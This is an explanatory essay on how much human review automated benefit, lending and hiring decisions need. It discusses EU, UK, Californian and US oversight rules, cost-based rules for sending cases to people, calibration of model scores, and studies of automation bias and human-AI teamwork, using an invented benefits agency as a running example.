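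The regulator didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough, so the case offers little guidance on the caseworker. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first, and the caseworker did spend ten seconds looking.

The Dutch regulator counted temporary deactivations as significant decisions because they cut off people's income. Similarly, the agency's system can hold the cleaner's money as soon as it flags her claim, before anyone opens the file. A one-day hold, the typical extra delay at the DWP, probably has too small an effect to count as significant. If the hold lasts six weeks, it may itself be an illegal automated decision, even if a caseworker later reviews the claim carefully.

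### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 applies to individual decisions and usually comes up after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build certain systems. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select staff, lenders use to assess credit, and public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The agency's system is in the last group.

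Article 14 of the act, on human oversight, places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, here the agency, to put in place. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows what each could mean at the agency.

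| The overseer must be able to | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The caseworker knows that half of all flags are wrong, and her supervisor can see when flags suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows her how easily people accept a "high risk" label |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.42 means the claimant is more likely honest than not |
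| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can pay a flagged claim |
| Intervene in the system or halt it safely | Somebody can stop the refusal letters without also stopping the payments |

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

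The caseworker could have all five abilities and still approve the refusal after ten seconds. Article 14 concerns what she can do, so a provider whose software lets her override the score has met that duty even if she never overrides it. A separate article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Expecting her to finish forty files by evening is hard to reconcile with "support", but the act doesn't limit how many files she can be given.

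*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the act places the duty concerning automation bias on providers, although the bias also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The paper also argues that a duty to keep people aware of a bias may be hard to enforce. A provider can print a warning above every score, but it cannot control the caseworker's workload or how her manager reacts when she clears too many claims.

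These rules don't apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk uses of this kind from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that summer and moved the date to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the international law firm Orrick, explains that systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must make even unmodified systems comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented agency bought its system in 2026, the cleaner could wait nearly four years for the protections in the table, although Article 22 already applies to her refusal.

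### Attempts to loosen Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewording it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The current text starts from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the proposed text would have stated that such decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met.

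The Commission also wanted to widen the contract exception. A bank that refuses loans automatically has to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, and an applicant can reply that its staff could have decided instead. Under the proposal, as explained in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the fact that a person could also take the decision would no longer have stopped an organisation from automating it. The change would matter a great deal to banks and to companies such as Uber, but less to the agency, which needs a statute anyway.

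The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, dropped the change in its draft of February 2026. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). That was an early draft, and a group of states led by Germany and Poland blocked a later version in June. EDRi still warned in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the package could make automated decisions easier to justify.

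The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position. Article 22 stays as it is in the meantime.

The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. This factor counts against treating the caseworker's involvement as meaningful, because she relied only on a profile of the cleaner.

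But failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations may make solely automated decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps a general ban, with exceptions, only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. If the cleaner's file contained a doctor's letter and the system used it, the agency would face a rule close to the old one.

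Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could decide that a signature like the caseworker's is enough. British policy on AI and rights is still under discussion, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on the subject in September 2026.

The British data protection regulator has found that some employers have staff review the promising applicants whom the software selects, but not the people it rejects. The rejections are therefore solely automated, even though the employer can truthfully say that a person reviews every candidate it hires. The rejected applicants are the ones who need the safeguards. The invented agency does better on this point, because its caseworkers open the files of people who stand to lose money. The legal test is whether a person was involved in the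 particular decision that harmed someone, so an organisation cannot make up for a missing review in one group with a careful review in another.

### California and the US federal government

California has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its privacy agency's regulations will apply to businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as decisions about loans, housing or jobs. Under these rules, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

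The regulations cover businesses and not public bodies, so suppose the caseworker now works for a mortgage lender and refuses applicants the way she refused the cleaner. She has the authority and may even understand the score, but because she ignores the other information in the file, the regulations treat the lender as using an automated system. The lender must then notify applicants in advance and, in most cases, either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

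California has also legislated on automated systems at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, almost a year after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 7. The vetoed bill addressed the wide range of decisions between full automation and independent human judgment. It would have barred employers from relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied "primarily" on one would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. A manager who dismissed someone after only glancing at a score would have broken that rule, whether or not the glance counted as human involvement.

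Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Systems that help decide who receives federal benefits will often qualify. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

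If the invented agency were American, these duties would apply whether or not a caseworker signed the decision, because the score was a principal basis for refusing the cleaner. That would be true even if the caseworker had spent ten minutes on the file. This rule removes the incentive to hire people just to click "approve". But under the memorandum, each agency decides what oversight is suitable, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system.

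## Which cases are sent to a person

The hypothetical agency sends 120,000 of its million claims to caseworkers instead of letting the system decide them, which is called referral. Nobody opens the other 880,000. The agency could choose which claims to refer in other ways.

The agency could have caseworkers review every decision. At £10 a review, this would cost £10 million a year, and caseworkers would spend most of their time on claims the system had already got right. Reviewing all adverse outcomes, meaning decisions that go against a claimant, is roughly what the agency does now, but it leaves fraudulent payments unexamined. Reviewing only high-stakes cases, such as claims from families close to eviction, focuses on claims where a mistake would do the most harm, though many of them may be easy to decide. Reviewing low-confidence cases focuses on claims the system is most likely to get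 wrong, provided its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Reviewing a random sample finds few errors for the money, but it covers every kind of claim.

### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule for low-confidence cases comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose an error costs £200, a review by a caseworker who never makes mistakes costs £10, and the system has a chance *p* of being wrong about a claim. Letting the system decide then costs *p* × £200 on average, so the review is cheaper when *p* is greater than 10/200, or 5%.

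Caseworkers do make mistakes. If they get 10% of such claims wrong, each review costs £10 plus an average of £20 in errors, and the limit rises to 30/200, or 15%. In general, the agency should refer a claim when

*p* > *r*/*e* + *q*

where *r* is the cost of a review, *e* the cost of an error and *q* the chance that the reviewer gets the claim wrong.

The ratio *r*/*e* gets smaller as errors become more costly. If an error costs £20,000 because a family loses its home, the price of a review adds only 0.05 percentage points to the limit. The decision to send a case to a person then depends mainly on whether the reviewer is less likely than the system to be wrong.

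If the agency's fraud scores are well calibrated, they supply *p*. The system would pay a claim that scored 0.04, with a 4% chance of being wrong. It would refuse the cleaner's claim, which scored 0.42, with a 58% chance of being wrong. The thresholds discussed earlier divide the million claims like this:

| Fraud score | Claims | Fraudulent | What the system would do alone | How often it would be wrong |
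|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 770,000 | 20,000 | Pay | 2.6% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 110,000 | 20,000 | Pay | 18% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 75,000 | 30,000 | Refuse | 60% |
| Above 0.50 | 45,000 | 30,000 | Refuse | 33% |

With a limit of 15%, the agency should refer every band except the first to caseworkers, a total of 230,000 claims, including 110,000 that it now pays without review. If the rule were applied claim by claim rather than by band, the system would also decide claims that scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and could refuse those above 0.85 by itself if the law allowed it. The next table compares the yearly costs if caseworkers make the wrong decision on 10% of the claims they review.

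| Claims reviewed | Cost of reviews | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 100,000 | £20.0m | £20.0m |
| 120,000 flagged claims | £1.2m | 52,000 | £10.4m | £11.6m |
| 230,000 claims above 0.10 | £2.3m | 43,000 | £8.6m | £10.9m |
| All | £10.0m | 100,000 | £20.0m | £30.0m |

Reviewing everything produces as many errors as reviewing nothing, because in the lowest band it replaces a system that is wrong 2.6% of the time with caseworkers who are wrong 10% of the time. This comparison is probably too harsh on the caseworkers, who should make fewer mistakes on easy claims, though they may do worse on hard ones. The caseworkers in the earlier example, who cleared 70% of honest claimants and 20% of fraudulent ones, got a quarter of the flagged claims wrong. At that rate the limit rises to 30%, and the agency should go back to reviewing only the flagged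 claims.

The limit also shifts if one error does more harm than the other. If refusing an honest tenant does £1,000 of harm and paying a fraudster does £200, the limit with perfect reviewers is 1% for refusals and 5% for payments. The system could then refuse a claim without review only if the claim scored above 0.99. An agency that assigns enough harm to wrongful refusals will therefore review nearly all adverse outcomes, even if it started from Chow's rule.

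### Learning to defer

The reviewer's chance of error, *q*, also varies from claim to claim. A caseworker may be good at resolving wage mismatches, because she can phone the employer, but poor at spotting forged payslips. In learning to defer, which David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel set out in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), developers train a model to predict whether the system or the reviewer will do better on each case. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "refer" as another answer the model could give, alongside answers such as "pay" and "refuse". During training, "refer" counts as a good answer when the human expert got that case right. They proved that the rule learned this way approaches the best possible rule as the data grows. To use their method, developers need past cases for which they know both the person's decision and the right answer.

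Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from Google, tested a simple version on medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. They left the diagnostic AI unchanged and added a small second model, CoDoC, whose only input is the AI's confidence score. For each score, CoDoC estimates from past cases whether the AI or the clinicians were more often right, and defers to whichever did better.

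The main test of CoDoC was a simulation using old mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC sent only some cases through this process and left the rest to the AI. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and callbacks for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the share of cancers detected stayed the same. But no patient's care depended on the result, and the radiologists had made their decisions years before, in ordinary working conditions. They might read differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases.

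Referral helped less in a test on tuberculosis. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better rule could have helped by fitting one to the test answers, but even that rule hardly improved the results. Choosing different cases won't make review worthwhile if the reviewer is seldom right where the system is wrong.

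They also found that when there were plenty of past cases, searching for the best cut-off scores worked about as well as their more elaborate method. An agency with a million claims a year could reasonably start with cut-offs. But a rule based only on scores can't be trained to send wage mismatches to caseworkers and forged payslips elsewhere.

A Swedish trial called MASAI has since tested a related arrangement on real patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the trial's software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with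 5.0 in the other group. Their reading workload was 44.2% lower, with no significant increase in false positives. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but a person still read every scan. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images, so the gain can't be credited to referral alone.

People can also refer cases to the AI. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) let the AI decide cases that radiologists had marked as uncertain. Another version used the more severe of the radiologist's and the AI's verdicts, and its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.83 for unaided radiologists. However, the four radiologists were all fairly junior, and the study excluded scans that experts had first classed as "probably benign", which are some of the hardest to judge.

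Some recent methods for learning to defer choose which person should get a case, as well as whether to send it to anyone. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested one on ordinary photographs labelled by three groups of people, with errors added so that each group was reliable on different subjects. The method learned to send pictures to suitable groups, and the people it consulted were right much more often than those chosen by a simple rule, which picked at random whenever the model's confidence was below 50%. Real caseworkers would be harder to match to claims, since their strengths are less clearly divided and can change.

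*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses reviewers whose accuracy changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses experts who already have too many cases. Other methods still assume more stable conditions. A benefits office would have missing expert answers, changes in how experts behave and limits on their availability, but *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover these problems.

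### When the scores are wrong

Chow's rule depends on knowing how likely the system is to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best results when the estimates of that probability contain errors, and proposed a separate cut-off for each type of output. Suppose 12% of the agency's claims with a score of 0.03 turn out to be fraudulent. With a 5% limit, the agency would pay these claims without review, even if its reviewers were perfect.

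A system can be badly calibrated even if it ranks cases perfectly. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) imagines a model that scores every faulty case 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 would miss every faulty case. An organisation therefore has to check its threshold against its own cases with known answers.

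Calibration has started to affect how testers rank commercial products. "Decision models" are AI models that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. A business typically acts on the answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, began scoring each answer from these models as

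50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

where *p* is the probability the model gave its answer and *c* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5, a wrong one given with 90% confidence scores 9.5, and a wrong one given with 30% confidence scores 45.5.

One part of the test asks 15 questions about each document and counts the document as correct only if all 15 answers are right. The model Clef got 36% of documents right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%, but their scores were equal because Celeris's confidence was closer to its real success rate. The score averages over every possible confidence threshold, while an agency uses only one or two. An agency that acts only on answers with at least 85% confidence should test how often those answers are wrong.

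The same test shows why an agency should apply the limit to the whole decision rather than to each fact. Drex Max v1.1, one of the best decision models, got 97% of individual answers right but all 15 answers right for only 63% of documents. If a claim depends on 15 facts and the system has a 3% chance of misreading each one, every fact is within a 5% limit, but the system may well misread at least one.

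### Confident mistakes

A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person can't catch errors the system makes with high confidence, and language models often answer when they should admit they don't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on many subjects. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer, which it calls the "hallucination rate".

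Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) puts the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

These percentages are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions, and declined about 37%. Argon answered 48% correctly, got about 2% wrong and declined half. If an office sent every declined question to a person, Argon would make fewer mistakes but leave considerably more work for staff.

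The questions are about general knowledge, so the rates could be very different for benefits files. But an agency that refers only the claims a language model marks as uncertain should first test how often the model marks the ones it can't decide correctly. If the model decides half of those anyway, the agency couldn't tell these decisions from correct ones.

### Unfamiliar cases and uneven errors

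A system may also give a confident score to a case unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the government extends the rent benefit to people who work through delivery apps and whose income changes every day. The agency's model will score their claims like any others, even though its training data includes no such claims. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved one of their diagnostic AI models to an American screening centre it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell. CoDoC still did better than both the AI and the radiologists there, but only after the team had refitted it with cases from the centre. The agency will have no decided claims from delivery workers at first, so caseworkers should review all these workers' claims, whatever the scores, until it has some.

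Errors can also concentrate in one group while the overall error rate stays acceptable. Suppose the agency lets its system refuse 10,000 claims with scores of about 0.90, and 1,000 turn out to be honest. The error rate is 10%, which matches the scores and is below the 15% limit. But if 1,000 of the claims come from people with several employers and 400 of those are honest, the system has wrongly refused 40% of that group's claims and about 7% of everyone else's. Under the agency's rule, a caseworker should have seen every claim in that group.

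Similarly, in the British mammogram test, the AI gave more false alarms than the radiologist among women over 70. CoDoC wasn't given the women's ages, but it sent more of these cases to a person because of the AI's scores, which made up much of the difference. Even so, it did no better for this group than the radiologist alone.

### Why a random sample is still needed

None of these failures would show up in the claims that caseworkers review. If the agency reviews only the 230,000 claims scored above 0.10, it can learn how often the system was wrong about those claims but not about the other 770,000. If the scores became less accurate and the lowest band held twice as many fraudulent claims, the caseworkers' results might not change.

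The agency can measure those errors dependably only by investigating a random sample of the unreviewed claims. Complaints reveal some mistakes, but claimants don't complain when they receive money they weren't entitled to. If the agency investigates 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the lowest band, it should find about 26 fraudulent ones. If it finds 80, the scores are too low or the claims have changed. Small groups, such as delivery riders, need extra sampling because a sample of all claimants may include very few of them. The right size for these samples depends partly on staffing.

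The work suits a different team from the one that decides individual claims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system if it gets worse.

Under Chow's rule, the agency would not do these reviews, because each costs £10 and even a perfect caseworker checking a claim with a 2.6% chance of error would prevent an average of only about £5 in losses. The agency accepts the extra cost to check whether the 2.6% is still right. The sample also gives it caseworkers' decisions on low-scoring claims, which it would need to train a model that learns when to defer.

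## How reviewers respond to a machine's recommendation

A caseworker who opens a referred claim usually sees the system's recommendation. She may overturn a wrong recommendation, but she may also overturn a right one, so review makes the agency's decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a decision has only two possible answers, such as pay or refuse, so that overturning a wrong output always gives the right one. Let *a* be the share of the system's outputs that are right, *h* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of right outputs that they overturn. The right decisions after review are the right outputs that reviewers left alone plus the wrong outputs that they corrected:

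final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review adds (1 − *a*)*h* and takes away *af*, so it helps only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

This is the earlier condition for flagged claims, rearranged as a ratio. If a system is right 90% of the time, it produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, so the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Reviewers must then be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one.

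Suppose the agency's caseworkers review all one million claims and overturn half of the wrong outputs. The number of wrong decisions left then depends on how many correct outputs they also overturn.

| Right outputs overturned | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 86% |
| 2% | 50,000 | 18,000 | 68,000 | 93.2% |

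Caseworkers who overturn 10% of right outputs catch half of the system's mistakes and still make the agency less accurate than the system alone.

The bar rises as systems improve, because a better system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil.

| System's accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | Limit on *f* if reviewers catch half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
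| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The caseworkers in the earlier example cleared 70% of the honest people whom the system flagged and 20% of the fraudulent ones, a ratio of 3.5. Half of the flags are wrong, so reviewing flagged claims reduces errors when this ratio is above 1, as it is here. If the caseworkers reviewed every claim in the same way, the ratio would have to exceed 9, and they would correct 70,000 errors but introduce 180,000.

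If overturning a right output does *k* times as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, reviewers do more good than harm only when their ratio exceeds *k* × *a*/(1 − *a*). The ratio is the share of wrong outputs they overturn divided by the share of right outputs they overturn, and *a* is the share of outputs that are right. Suppose refusing an honest tenant does £1,000 of harm and paying a fraudster does £200. When caseworkers review refusals, a bad override pays a fraudster and a missed error leaves an honest tenant without money, so *k* is 0.2. If 90% of refusals are right, the ratio must exceed 1.8, compared with 9 if both mistakes did equal harm. When caseworkers review payments, *k* is 5, so at the same accuracy the ratio must exceed 45. Caseworkers with a ratio of 5 would therefore do more good than harm on refusals, even though they would make those decisions less accurate.

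### How judgment goes wrong

Automation bias lowers *h*. The caseworker with forty files accepts a wrong refusal without opening the payslips because the screen shows "high risk". She may also miss a problem the system didn't flag, because she has stopped looking for problems herself.

Unwarranted distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, raises *f*. A caseworker who remembers one absurd flag may start to override the system whenever its output goes against her instinct. The override rate alone isn't enough to detect this aversion, just as the agreement rate alone isn't enough to detect automation bias. If caseworkers overturn 100,000 of a million outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time, final accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if every override was a mistake, to 100%, if every override was correct.

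Some reviewers accept advice mainly when it suits their prejudices. If a system wrongly flags 1,000 honest people from each of two groups, and caseworkers clear 70% of the group they like and 30% of the other, the agency will refuse 300 honest people from the first group and 700 from the second. An auditor who tested only the software would miss this disparity.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would get into trouble if released. Seeing a risk score made participants' predictions more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the score's. The score also raised participants' risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

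In a later experiment with 2,140 laypeople, published in 2021, Green and Chen showed that a risk score can also change how people weigh competing aims. Some participants decided whether the government should lend homeowners money for home improvements. Seeing a risk score helped them predict risk more accurately, but it also made them more reluctant to take risks, and they gave out 8.3% less aid as a result. They gave less weight to the loan programme's other aim of helping people.

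A conscientious reviewer can still count the same evidence twice. The cleaner's score of 0.42 already reflects the mismatch between her declared income and her tax record. A caseworker who notices it in the file may treat it as a further reason for suspicion. Suppose such mismatches are three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. A score of 0.42 means odds of about 0.72 (0.42/0.58), and multiplying by three gives odds of 2.17, or a probability of 68%. The caseworker now thinks the cleaner is probably a fraudster, without any evidence that wasn't already included in the score.

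A phone call to the employer can add new evidence because the model has no input for it. Suppose the employer confirms late reporting, and this is four times as likely when the claimant is honest. The odds of fraud then fall from 0.72 to 0.18, which lowers the probability from about 42% to 15%. The caseworker needs to know which facts went into the score to avoid counting them twice.

### A test with a discriminatory adviser

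The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a loan of 100 tokens (€4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

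The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality and was less accurate, at 85% compared with about 92%.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A third chose without help, and the rest saw grades from one version of the model. The researchers told those who saw grades which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

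The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Lenders with the generic model got back an average of 109.8 tokens per loan, compared with 109.1 for lenders with no model. Following the generic model every time would have returned 119.8.

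If the agency's caseworkers followed their system 55% of the time, whether or not it was right, they would overturn 45% of its correct outputs along with 45% of its wrong ones. Only 54% of final decisions would be correct.

The advice still passed on some of the model's bias. Professionals who chose without a model tended to favour women, and the fair model removed this preference. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the generic model turned the preference into discrimination against women. Their fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is less consistent on this point. In one of its analyses, the generic model only weakened the overall preference for women, while male professionals' choices turned against women. The generic model had a clearer effect on nationality, making professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair model didn't remove German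 professionals' existing bias against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. But the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as strongly when they had no model. They seem to have already held these prejudices, and there is little sign that the model's advice increased the effect of those prejudices on their choices.

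The task may have encouraged the professionals to ignore the model, since few managers hire people for five minutes of mental arithmetic. They also got no feedback on their own performance or the model's. An agency probably couldn't fix this kind of problem by asking its staff how much they rely on a system, because professionals in the experiment who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it.

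### When people and machines do better together

The Joint Research Centre's result is one of many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

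People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better than people, but beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI.

In one study, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. To improve on the AI in either task, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. They did this only with the birds, where they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90%.

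Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The agency presumably bought its system because it expected the system to be more accurate than its staff, so its staff may not be good judges of when to trust it. But the experiments measured accuracy and similar aspects of performance, not whether the cleaner got a hearing. The comparison with "the better of the two" also requires testing both on the same cases, which the agency may not have done.

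*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people lose accuracy, using more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and rejected its answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

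Those figures imply that in 100 typical cases, people overturned about 14 of the AI's 77 right answers and corrected about 10 of its 23 wrong ones. In the formula, *f* was therefore about 18% and *h* about 45%, so the ratio of *h* to *f* was 2.5, below the required 3.3. People were good at resisting bad advice, but their stubbornness also made them reject good advice, which the AI gave more often.

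The same study simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected only 47% of its wrong answers. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

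### Whether reviewers can learn

Participants in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical paper, participants had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 told any participants the correct answer after each case.

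When participants had this feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* of 0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong, and people may need to see some results before they can tell useful explanations from misleading ones.

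None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between the studies could explain the pattern. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons involved both feedback and explanations. The reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, is a good reason to run an experiment that varies feedback, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

The agency's caseworkers seldom find out whether the people they refused were honest, so they are in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback. They could work for years without learning which of the system's flags to distrust.

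### Tests with language models

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older systems that sort cases into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the results may not apply to current models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers and extract results, and checked samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

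On average, people with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

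In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on questions about science, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of laypeople. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added no more than 8.9 points. The team's best rule added 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

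On questions where the model had little confidence, the team showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of this gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, too little to rule out chance. People tended to fix on the first answer shown, even when the second was correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a fact-checking experiment, where the kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong.

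These participants were laypeople answering some very hard questions. A caseworker knows more about benefits than most of them knew about graduate-level science, so she might catch more of a model's mistakes.

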